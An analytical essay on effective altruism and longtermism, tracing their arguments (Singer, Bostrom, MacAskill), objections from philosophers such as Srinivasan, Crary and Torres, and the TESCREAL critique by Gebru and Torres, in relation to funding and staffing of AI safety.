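# The backlash against effective altruism and longtermism, and its effect on AI safety

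## Effective altruism, longtermism and the future they describe

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement, and a set of organisations, that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and time can do the most good. Longtermism, which developed within EA, is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. People from both have helped to fund and staff AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems under control and prevent them from causing large-scale harm. Both have drawn hostility from philosophers, critics of the harms AI does now, the political left, the technology industry and, since September 2026, the Trump administration.

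### From the drowning child to the far future

Effective altruism's founding argument predates the movement. Singer (1972) made it in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, written while war and a cyclone were making refugees of nine million people in East Bengal. He argued that a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and save the child, even if it means getting muddy clothes. He traced this to the principle that anyone who can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. The principle applies regardless of how far away the people in need are or how many others could help but do not. Singer concluded that giving to famine relief is a duty, and that people do wrong when they spend the money on new clothes they do not need.

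Acting on that conclusion requires some idea of which gifts work. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance to start GiveWell, which rates charities by how much good they do. Earlier ratings had looked at overheads and executive pay. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give away at least a tenth of their income. An AFP explainer published in Hong Kong's The Standard in autumn 2026 lists global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk as the movement's three main causes. Some early members took highly paid jobs to give the salary away. The best known was Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who later went to prison for fraud.

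The third cause came partly from outside EA. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) had defined the category as dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. An online community called the rationalists grew around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and many of its members feared that a superintelligent AI would be such a danger. Many rationalists were also part of EA. Prospect magazine observed that MacAskill extended Singer's point about distance from space to time, arguing that if a child's pain matters equally on the other side of the world, it matters equally a thousand years from now.

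### The longtermist argument

MacAskill put the case to a general audience in his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*. It has three premises.

1. Future people count morally.
2. There may be very many of them.
3. People alive now can affect how their lives go.

William MacAskill illustrates the claim that future people matter with a hiker who drops a glass bottle on a trail. If a child will cut herself on the shards, it hardly matters whether she does so next week or in a hundred years. To show how many future people there could be, he supposes that humanity lasts about a million years, as long as a typical mammal species, at its present size, which gives eighty trillion people still to come. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation that he co-founded, he distinguished longtermism, on which the far future is one of society's key priorities, from strong longtermism,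 on which it is the most important one. He was confident of longtermism but less happy to defend strong longtermism in public.

Bostrom worked the best-known version of the sum in a 2013 paper. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives.

Now suppose that some project lowers the chance of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻² and a millionth is 10⁻⁶, so the reduction is 10⁻⁸, and

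10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

The project is worth a hundred million lives in expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Nobody could identify the people saved. The project would almost certainly make no difference, and all of its expected value comes from the tiny chance that it does.

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) compares such calculations with the benefit of spending the same money on insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for roughly $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The paper borrows rough estimates of the size of the future, some of which include "digital life", meaning conscious computer programs.

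| Where civilisation lives | Future lives, biological | Future lives, with digital life |
|---|---|---|
| Earth only | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 10⁴⁵ |

A billion dollars spent on bednets saves 250,000 lives. Using the smallest figure, a billion dollars spent on preventing extinction would match that if it cut the risk by one part in 400 million. The larger rows favor preventing extinction far more strongly, and they dominate any average. Greaves and MacAskill point out that someone who gives only a 0.01% chance to a fully settled Milky Way must still add 10³² lives to the expected total. They accept that an argument that depends on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits may need a controversial assumption about how to treat such probabilities.

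### Two pictures of a good future

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) had already described the kind of world in the bottom rows of that table. It starts from the fact that starlight is going unused when an advanced civilisation could use its energy to sustain happy lives. The local supercluster holds about 10¹³ stars. If each supported ten billion biological humans, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than 10¹³ potential lives. If the stars were instead surrounded with computers running simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

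Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should put safety ahead of speed, even though this looks like a case for the fastest possible technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas a realistic delay lasts years or decades, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He added that someone who cares only about people who exist now, or who will exist anyway, has a reason to hurry, because people alive today can enjoy the new technology only if it arrives before they die. This qualification matters for later disputes with the technology industry.

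In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill first describes a world where everyone lives as well as the happiest people in today's richest countries, without poverty, with medical care and with as much freedom as possible. He then says that the future could be far better than that. A rich Englishman of 1700 could not have imagined anaesthesia or votes for women, and people now are probably no better able to imagine the best futures. He hopes for a "morally exploratory world", one that keeps improving its values instead of fixing them early. He treats space settlement as a possibility that would multiply the number of people, and he does not claim that a wonderful future is likely.

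*The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review in The New Republic, interprets the book's good future as accelerated growth leading, through AI, to cosmic conquest by beings only remotely related to humans. That is a slanted summary of the book, but it is fairly close to the large rows of the table.

MacAskill has since moved towards the question of what a good future would contain. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) separates "surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-worthless future this century, from "flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity does survive. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that in his 2022 book MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, below 1% of what it could be, a figure he later revised. On this view, an Earth turned into a paradise could still be a failure, because a civilisation that never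 settled space would forgo most of the value open to it. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, written by someone else, gives that example. Few people outside the movement would call such an Earth a failure. Asked in a later interview with 80,000 Hours what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings looks like, MacAskill said that he, a moral philosopher, had "no clue".

### Which premises a critic can refuse

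In Bostrom's calculation, a life that never begins is as great a loss as a life cut short. That assumption belongs to the total view in population ethics, on which an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains. Eight billion people with a well-being of 80 each have a total of 640 billion. Sixteen billion people at 50 have a total of 800 billion, so the second world is better on this view, although everyone in it is worse off than everyone in the first. By the same reasoning, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people who thrive. Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion. MacAskill holds a close relative of the total view, on which a new life adds value only if its well-being is above a low positive threshold.

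Many philosophers reject the first premise. Plant (2023) objected in a review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, that most people of the far future are hypothetical, because whether they ever exist depends on what people do now. A stranger on the other side of the world already exists and can be harmed, but it is much less clear that never bringing a person into existence harms her. Philosophers who hold this "intuition of neutrality" think that making people happy is good, but that creating happy people is neither good nor bad. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill replied with an appeal to symmetry. Nearly everyone agrees that it would be wrong to create a life of pure torment, so a life of pure joy ought to count in favour of creating it. Neutralists then have to explain why misery counts and joy does not, and philosophers have published serious attempts to do so. The dispute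 remains open, and Plant complained that MacAskill had told lay readers his premises were simple and not very controversial.

If the calculation leaves out everyone whose existence is at stake, it counts only the eight billion people now alive, and the same project that lowers extinction risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth 80 lives instead of a hundred million.

The second premise is the hardest to deny, since the future may well be large, but the argument depends on its expected size. Ord has put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If the risk stayed that high every century, humanity would survive about five more centuries on average, a tiny fraction of the billion years in Bostrom's calculation. The large numbers therefore depend on a belief that the present danger is temporary and that people who get through it will be much safer afterwards.

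Plant challenged the third premise with the historical record. MacAskill's example of the longest-lasting influence is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant doubted this, and noted that even if they had brought abolition forward by 300 years, that would be short compared with a million years. He also invoked the non-identity problem. A policy adopted today changes who meets whom and which children are born, so that Bob is born instead of Angela. The policy has not made Bob's life better, because he would not have existed without it. A supporter of the total view can answer that the world is better if it contains the happier of the two, but this again relies on the total view.

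Someone who grants all three premises need not accept that the long-term future is a key moral priority. Plant parodies the argument by reasoning that philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can improve their lives, so philosophers are a key moral priority. The argument also needs a reason why the future outranks other claims, and the strong version relies on expected value and a principle linking value to duty. Greaves and MacAskill's principle is that when enough is at stake, ordinary moral constraints and personal prerogatives become insignificant by comparison. Mogensen rejects this principle in *Staking Our Future*. If he is right, one can agree that far-future effects matter most to the value of an act and still deny that anyone is obliged to maximise them. In a working paper for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, Heikkinen argues that Greaves and MacAskill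 have not shown the mistake in views on which small benefits to many people do not simply add up to outweigh one person's large claim.

Some critics also suspect that the longtermist argument is a trick that relies on tiny probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a sympathetic blog essay on MacAskill's book, replies that the chance of affecting the future is more like 1% than one in a hundred million. If that is right, the case for reducing extinction risk doesn't need tiny probabilities, and it largely doesn't need longtermism either, because lowering the risk by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people already alive.

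### Money and people in AI safety

Longtermists came to focus on AI because of that third premise. In the 2022 interview, MacAskill named pandemics and artificial intelligence as their two main concerns. An AI able to do research could compress centuries of technological change into years, and if the resulting systems had aims indifferent to human welfare, the loss might be permanent.

EA donors acted on this early. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a sister organisation of GiveWell, is the largest EA-linked funder in the field. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, notes that it reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours steered graduates towards the subject, arguing in *The case for reducing existential risks* that civilisation's first priority should be to survive. The AI company Anthropic had deep EA ties through its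 early staff and funders, including Bankman-Fried. Its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Karnofsky, who once roomed with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Yet neither of the Amodeis has identified as an effective altruist, and Dario Amodei says he is not part of the movement.

They are not unusual in this. EA is a loose movement, and any count of its members in AI safety depends on who accepts the label, but many researchers in the field do not. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960, twelve years before Singer's essay, that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers had specified badly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, became concerned about the danger through computer science. An engineer can work on stopping a language model from deceiving its users without holding any view about humanity's distant future. Plant said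 in 2023 that after the release of GPT-4 advanced AI already looked like a very present concern, which people had reason to care about whether or not they were longtermists.

### Four targets of hostility

Critics of EA or longtermism may be attacking any of four things, and evidence about one often has no bearing on the others.

A movement's value content is what it says is good and worth aiming at. For effective altruism and longtermism, this includes the total view, the moral weight of people who do not yet exist, concern for digital minds and the hope of settling the galaxy. Someone may find these ideas repellent and still want strict tests for AI systems.

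Effective altruists' methods are to calculate expected value, compare causes impartially, and follow arguments even to strange conclusions. A critic of these methods might share the aim of helping the poor but distrust the calculations.

The movement's policies are the actions its members want governments and companies to take, such as slowing or regulating AI development. An official who thinks a slowdown would let China take the lead opposes a policy, whatever he thinks about future generations.

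"The people" here means the movement's members, donors and institutions, including their conduct, wealth and connections. The fraud at Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX damaged them, but it has no logical bearing on whether future people matter morally.

Public attacks usually mix these. The label TESCREAL, an acronym for seven ideologies, joins a set of values to the people said to hold them, and the Pentagon's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" leaves unclear which of these it targets. In a leader that the Hindustan Times ran in India as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, The Economist accuses the movement's American critics of finding it "easier to play the nerd than the ball", then criticises nearly everything about the movement itself. It admires the commitment to evidence but doubts that anyone can do calculations over trillions of lives. It calls some of the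 resulting morality repugnant, and ends by criticising a small group in Silicon Valley, many of whom think that only they can be trusted with the technology.

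## Objections from philosophers before the FTX collapse

Philosophers were criticizing effective altruism years before FTX collapsed in November 2022. Amia Srinivasan did so in 2015 and Alice Crary in 2021, when the public still knew the movement mainly for charity. Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, criticized longtermism itself in 2021.

### Leaving institutions alone

Srinivasan criticised *Doing Good Better*, MacAskill's 2015 guide to effective giving, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a review for the London Review of Books. The review begins with how MacAskill compares good deeds. He measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where a year in full health counts as one. A year of blindness counts as 0.4, so curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 gains 0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs. Giving antiretroviral drugs to a 40-year-old with AIDS gains 6.5.

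MacAskill then considers what would have happened without each person's contribution. A doctor working in a poor country might save 300 lives over a career, but somebody else would probably have taken the job and saved most of them. A financier who gives $50,000 a year for 40 years to a bednet charity that saves a life for every $3,400 can expect to save about 580 people whom nobody else would have saved.

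Srinivasan objected that donors who rely on such calculations look for the best use of their next pound while taking the rest of the world as given, including the rules of trade, debt and labour. In her view those rules are among the deep causes of misery, along with imperialism, war and racial and gender subordination. MacAskill wrote almost nothing about these causes in his book, which uses the word "oppression" once. She called effective altruism a conservative movement so far, and suspected that it owed some of its success to comforting people who benefited from the status quo.

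She did not think the theory required this. If effective altruists are committed to whatever does the most good, they might have to support an anti-capitalist revolution. She observed that Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx while he wrote *Capital*, which is an example of earning to give.

Crary (2021) reports in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* that philosophers who defend the movement, such as Brian Berkey, Jeff Sebo and Peter Singer, admit to a "measurability bias", a tendency to favour whatever a randomised trial can detect. They reply that the cure is to apply effective altruism more faithfully, using tools from history and political theory to assess political movements too.

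Srinivasan had doubts about that solution. MacAskill once helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. He took the historical odds of such a student becoming an MP, one in thirty, estimated the resources an MP controls, and valued her candidacy at £8 million. Srinivasan argued that nobody could do this for a revolutionary, because it would mean putting a value and a probability on a society unlike any that exists. The more political the problem, she thought, the more an effective altruist has to rely on the same judgement as everyone else.

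This is a good objection to the claim that effective altruists have a special method, but a weaker objection to their practice, since someone using ordinary judgement can still ask which reforms matter most and who is already working on them.

The complaint about measurement also does not fit existential risk well, because the effect of a grant on the chance of human extinction is extremely hard to measure. Yet the subject dominated much of an effective altruism conference at Google's headquarters that summer. Srinivasan argued that when the probabilities are guesses, users can get whatever answer they want from a model, and that people in Silicon Valley want to hear that their work is overwhelmingly important to humanity. She described the movement's remedy as more money for AI research, without distinguishing research on making AI safe from research on making it more capable. Funders did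 not always keep the two separate either, as with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI two years later.

### The point of view of the universe

Srinivasan also objected to the standpoint from which effective altruists make moral judgements. MacAskill had visited a hospital in Addis Ababa that treats women with obstetric fistula, a childbirth injury, and some of the women had hugged him. He later decided against giving to the hospital's main charity. He reasoned that his connection to these women was arbitrary, so favouring them would be unfair to people he could help more. Srinivasan replied that people's ties to their friends and families are arbitrary in the same sense. In her view, someone who sits with a bereaved friend should do it because their friend is in distress, not because they have already done enough good elsewhere that week.

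Crary's central objection is that effective altruism judges value from a detached standpoint. To say that one act does the "most good", she argues, a person has to rank outcomes from what the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe. But on her account values are part of the social world, and only someone with the right sensitivities can recognise them, just as an outsider may miss an insult in a conversation. She takes this view from a group of women who did philosophy at Oxford during and after the Second World War, including Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. If they are right, a detached observer loses the ability to see what matters and falls back on the values he already held. Benevolence is then one part of acting well, alongside giving people what they are owed, and there is no overall quantity of good to maximise.

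Crary thinks this means effective altruists cannot answer the complaint about institutions by adding better tools, because judging a movement for social change takes an engaged understanding of the injustice it is fighting, and their method requires them to set that understanding aside.

Crary's test case was animals. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that rates animal charities on effective altruist lines, gave nine organisations one of its two highest ratings for 2019. At least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The group said it was more confident in its assessments of short-term welfare gains than in those of long-term efforts at systemic change. Crary gave examples of work that such ratings miss, including vegan groups in Black neighbourhoods that work through churches and street markets, and campaigns in the global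 South against the spread of factory farms. She called effective altruism "a textbook case of moral corruption", because it benefits from donors who make their money in an economic system that the movement declines to criticise.

Some effective altruists treat these objections as self-indulgence. They read the philosopher Bernard Williams, whom such critics often cite, as telling people to protect their own integrity even when that means doing the wrong thing. Crary answers that the objection is about knowledge, and that an observer with no particular point of view cannot tell what the right thing is.

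A better reply is that donors have to choose. Somebody with £1,000 and two applicants must compare them, however well developed her moral sense. Crary compares results too. She ends by advising opponents of factory farming to abandon effective altruism for politically informed efforts, because only those have a chance of being "more than accidentally effective". She also grants that the welfare reforms may spare many animals pain, and that they could either hasten the end of industrial farming or help to prolong it. Her account of moral knowledge does not answer the factual question of which will happen.

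The argument also depends on her view of what values are, which many philosophers reject. She suggests that the rival view has long been dominant partly because of ideology, which may be so but would not make it false. The engaged standpoint also has blind spots. People who judge from within their own circle have often overlooked foreigners and animals, which is the failing that Singer's drowning child example was meant to expose.

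### Potential and living people

Crary's 2021 article barely discussed the far future. She took up that subject in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, in April 2023, after FTX had failed. Torres, a former longtermist who had written a book defending the general idea, had already criticized it in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), which Current Affairs published that July. In a second essay, published in Aeon that autumn, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system" in the world, and the line soon appeared in a discussion thread, *mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life* (2021).

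Torres accepts that people matter equally whenever they live, and that everyone ought to make sacrifices for future generations. But Torres objects to the longtermist idea of "potential", meaning everything humanity could still become, and to treating its loss as the worst thing that could happen. To show what this implies, Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other raises the chance that 10¹⁴ unborn people will come to exist by a millionth of a percentage point. Since 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ is a million, the two are equally good on the total view, so Greaves and MacAskill would have to toss a coin, which Torres hopes nobody else would do.

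Many readers will agree, and those who think creating happy people is morally neutral already have a theory that explains why. The buttons give someone who has rejected that theory no new reason to accept it, only a vivid illustration of the unwelcome implications of rejecting it.

The essays also cite evidence that longtermists rank things this way. Bostrom had written that the world wars and other such calamities were "mere ripples" in the big picture. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at one in 1,000, and from superintelligent machines at one in ten. Torres inferred that longtermists would not be much concerned if billions of people died in a warming world, so long as enough of civilisation survived.

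The fullest answer was *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* by Avital Balwit, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom ran in Oxford. It shows that some of the quotations were cut in ways that changed their meaning. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that priorities "one, two, three, and four" should be to reduce existential risk. In the original, the sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", and Bostrom is not one. Bostrom did call the collapse of civilisation "a small misstep for mankind", but he went on to suggest that in practice people should perhaps regard both collapse and extinction as unimaginably bad.

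On climate, Balwit says that longtermists ask where one more pound would do the most good, not how the whole world should divide its money. Philanthropists already give between $5 billion and $9 billion a year to climate work, and she thought that no major funder was then supporting nuclear security. This is a fair defence of longtermists' donations, but it doesn't address the ranking of outcomes, which the two buttons were about.

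### The passage in Beckstead's dissertation

The most notorious quotation in Torres's essays is from the philosopher Nick Beckstead. In his Rutgers doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), he wrote that it now seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal.

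The passage comes in Beckstead's discussion of what would change if his main argument were right. He separates the immediate benefits of a good deed from its "ripple effects", the consequences that spread through other people over generations. A child cured of blindness may grow up to be a more productive worker, which helps others, who help others in turn. If most of the value of any act lies in these later effects, priorities may shift. Beckstead had come to think that reducing suffering in factory farming mattered less, relative to other things, than he had believed, because it would do little to shape the far future. He also suggests that saving a life in a rich country may have larger ripple effects than saving one in a poor country, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers.

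He had qualified these claims in advance. By "important" he meant only good or bad consequences for the world in general. He set aside justice, special obligations and how much the present generation should sacrifice. He had no great confidence in his thesis, and said that nobody knew how much ordinary actions affect the distant future or whether the effects are good.

Torres summarises him as saying that "we should actually care more about people in rich countries", which he did not say. Torres's stronger point is that many poor countries are poor partly because of colonialism and exploitation, so a ranking by productivity counts the results of past injustice against its victims. Torres then connected the passage with white supremacy, in the legal scholar Frances Lee Ansley's sense of the term, and the related accusation of eugenics later became part of the TESCREAL critique.

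Balwit responds that Beckstead regards all lives as having the same intrinsic value and was comparing only their side effects. Other things are also far from equal, because money goes much further in poor countries. MacAskill's rule of thumb is that a pound does about a hundred times as much good there. If that holds for saving lives, the ripple effects of saving a life in a rich country would have to be worth a hundred times as much before a donor had reason to give there instead. By Balwit's account, Beckstead himself joined Giving What We Can in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty, and donated thousands of dollars while living on about $20,000 a year as a student. MIRI, an AI safety institute, notes in its 2013 interview *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* that he had been Giving What We Can's director of research.

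This clears Beckstead of thinking that the poor matter less, but his method still offends most people's idea of equal treatment, because it lets productivity decide whose rescue is more important, even if only as a tie-breaker. He did not claim that his conclusion settled what anyone should do, and a reader who gives justice its own weight can accept his estimate of the side effects without acting on it.

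### Could longtermism license atrocity?

Torres's gravest charge concerns what a government might do with these ideas. It has three steps.

1. Losing humanity's potential would be vastly worse than any disaster from which humanity recovers.
2. A minute reduction in the chance of that loss is therefore worth more than a very large number of living people.
3. A leader who believes this, and thinks that the end justifies the means, could accept mass killing in exchange for a minute reduction.

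Torres takes the worry from Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who otherwise supports longtermism and, according to Balwit, resents being quoted as though he did not. In his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*, Häggström imagines that the head of the CIA tells the American president about a madman somewhere in Germany who is building a weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Nobody knows who or where he is, and the only sure way to stop him is to kill everyone in the country.

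The attack would kill Germany's roughly 80 million people. On Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, removing a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would save 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, 125 times as many. If only the eight billion people now alive count, the attack would be monstrous, because it would save only 8,000 lives in expectation.

A strict maximiser who counts only living people and recognises no limits on what may be done to them would still destroy Germany once the madman's chance of success passed about one in a hundred. Adding 10¹⁶ future lives lowers that threshold to one in 125 million. Longtermism therefore makes unconstrained maximising, which is already dangerous, far more so, because a risk too small for anyone to estimate can become an excuse for killing.

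Greaves and MacAskill defend longtermism without assuming consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. They argue separately about what is best and what people ought to do, so a president could accept their ranking of outcomes, agree that the attack has the better expected result, and still refuse to order it because murder is wrong.

The problem is the principle they use to get from value to duty, that constraints matter less as the stakes grow. They apply it to spending money, which doesn't require killing anyone, but it is dangerous in Häggström's case, which does. Many philosophers who believe in constraints think that they give way when enough lives are at stake, and 10¹⁰ expected lives would be enough for a good number of them. To forbid the attack, the rule against killing must either be absolute or exclude gains that come from multiplying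 huge numbers by tiny probabilities.

Balwit also appeals to moral uncertainty, the idea that people should allow for the possibility that their moral theory is mistaken, which is the subject of a book by MacAskill and Ord. Whether it helps here depends on how a person combines the theories. One rule is to weight each theory by how likely the person thinks it is and how much it says is at stake. Under this rule, the theories with the highest stakes tend to decide the outcome. Even a 1% credence in the total view adds 100 million expected lives in favor of the attack, more than it would kill, and the other theories could outweigh that only if they treated killing as much worse than failing to save. Another rule is to do only what looks acceptable on every theory the person takes seriously, which rules out the attack. Balwit has something like this second rule in mind when she says that uncertainty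 discourages acts that are not "robustly good".

There is also a practical reply, which I find the most persuasive against this particular case.

A nuclear attack on a large country could start a wider war and wreck the cooperation needed to deal with other dangers. If it raised the chance of human extinction by more than one in a million, it would be a mistake by the longtermist's own calculation. Balwit argues more generally that a version of longtermism that recommends harming the long-term future is too crude. This reply is weaker against a smaller crime that the perpetrator expects nobody to discover.

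Longtermists had noticed the underlying problem. Beckstead's dissertation has a chapter on what he calls fanaticism, the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however slight, beats any chance of a finite one. He showed that rejecting it conflicts with other principles that seem obvious, admitted that he had no solution, and recommended continuing to use the inconsistent principles "tastefully". That leaves the limits to the good sense of whoever does the calculation, and Torres fears people who lack it. Torres also notes that Bostrom had kept preventive violence and a global surveillance system among the options for protecting humanity's future.

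Balwit's remaining defence is that longtermists are unusually careful people, many of them vegetarians and regular donors. That is some evidence about the longtermists of the time, but very little about a future head of state.

### Who read the critics

Srinivasan's review reached readers well beyond philosophy. Marginal Revolution, a widely read economics blog, praised it within weeks in *Left-wing critique of effective altruism* (2015), and some effective altruists urged the movement to learn from it. MacAskill's book had partly persuaded Srinivasan, and halfway through it she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly, a charity he recommends that gives cash to poor households.

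Crary first presented her case in June 2020 in *Letter to a Young Philosopher*, a talk to Oxford students. A committed effective altruist who summarised it in *Alice Crary's philosophical-institutional critique of EA* found it perhaps more compelling than any other broad criticism from outside the movement. *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), a post on the popular philosophy blog Leiter Reports, endorsed Crary's article but singled out as decisive its complaint about institutions, which she had inherited from others.

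Torres got a more hostile reception. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Phil Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a reply to Torres's earlier short book, conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but argued that newer versions of longtermism, such as Ord's, escape them. Torres answered Balwit's reply with *A Harmful Idea*, which reproduced her entire text with corrections inserted and pointed out that she was defending her boss.

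The critics appear to have changed little. MacAskill had stopped recommending the parts of banking that he thought did direct harm before Srinivasan's review appeared. Animal Charity Evaluators began to consider diversity when it assessed charities, but Crary dismissed this step because the underlying method stayed the same. Meanwhile, funding grew, and Balwit estimated that spending on longtermist causes was about $200 million a year, with about $20 billion more committed by sympathetic philanthropists.

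## The TESCREAL critique

Torres's 2021 essays were about longtermism and the Oxford philosophers who defended it. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru grouped longtermism with six related ideologies, from the transhumanism of the 1980s to effective altruism, and called the group TESCREAL, after the seven initials. They argued that these ideologies explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do most or all of the mental work people do. They traced the ideologies' values to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century.

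Gebru came to the subject from AI ethics, a field of research and advocacy focused on the harms AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour exploitation. She had worked at Google, which she says fired her for raising concerns about language models, and then founded the research institute DAIR. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 conversation with Torres, she recalled an acquaintance returning more than ten years earlier from an effective altruism conference where the investor Peter Thiel had told the audience that anyone who wanted to save the world should work on AI. Gebru thought this ridiculous, but such people were then on the fringe of her field and she could avoid them. By 2023 they were funding the field's largest projects, and she felt that they were "actually preventing me from doing my job".

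### The seven letters

Torres explained the acronym in June 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*.

| Letters | Ideology | Central idea | Leading figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to go beyond present human biological limits | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957 |
| E | Extropianism | Perpetual progress and self-transformation; the first organised transhumanist movement | Max More |
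| S | Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will set off change too fast for people to comprehend | Ray Kurzweil |
| C | Cosmism (the modern kind) | Humans will merge with machines, settle space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel |
| R | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| EA | Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning can show how to do the most good | William MacAskill |
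| L | Longtermism | Positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill |

In Torres's account, each ideology grew out of earlier ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both part of the Extropian movement. Yudkowsky founded the rationalist website LessWrong in 2009 because he thought building a utopia would take a lot of clear thinking. Effective altruists then applied the rationalists' tools, such as expected value, to morality. Some of them became longtermists after learning from cosmology how many people the universe could hold, since Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸ future digital people far exceeds the 1.3 billion people now in poverty. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top of it.

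This history fits longtermism better than effective altruism. As Torres points out, Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined it in transhumanist terms. But two of effective altruism's sources are older than the rationalist community. GiveWell opened two years before LessWrong, and Singer published his drowning child argument seven years before Yudkowsky was born.

Torres defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies, and gives Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples. This definition is very loose. It includes nearly every longtermist, because longtermism developed inside effective altruism. It also includes someone who donates bednets and reads LessWrong but has no interest in immortality.

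### From a drafting problem to a paper

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL to save space in a draft. Whenever they mentioned Bostrom, they had to explain that he was a transhumanist, a former Extropian, a colleague of the cosmist Goertzel, a friend of the rationalists and effective altruists, and a founder of longtermism. Other people in the draft needed similar lists.

People were using the abbreviation well before the paper came out. Gebru used it often on social media, and by June 2023 the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had used or investigated it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI developed fast, put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

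The paper, subtitled *Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*, appeared in April 2024 in a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reported in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, believed a small group of rich industrialists constrained what computer scientists could say in their own mainstream publications.

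In the abstract that the Center for Genetics and Society reproduced, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application, but nobody can properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They ask why the field nevertheless treats AGI as an unquestioned goal. They answer that people in the AGI movement hold values inherited from eugenics, that a close network of thinkers and donors spread those values, and that its members expect AGI to bring about utopia. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists their evidence as the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and connections, and historical work on eugenics. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

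A reader could agree that AGI is untestable but think the race to build it comes from greed, or accept the history but think the testing problem can be solved.

### Descent from eugenics

Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began after Darwin with Francis Galton, whose followers wanted people with "desirable" traits to have more children and people they considered unfit to have fewer. Changing a population this way would take many generations. From the 1970s, genetic engineering made it seem possible to alter people within a single generation, and a second wave of enthusiasts took up this idea in the 1990s.

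Huxley is the main link between the waves. He was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962 and an early transhumanist. According to Torres, transhumanists extended the eugenicists' thinking by reasoning that if breeding or technology could produce the best possible humans, there was no reason not to go further and create a superior species. Modern transhumanists want individuals to choose their own enhancements, an approach philosophers call "liberal eugenics". Torres doubts that such a programme would stay liberal.

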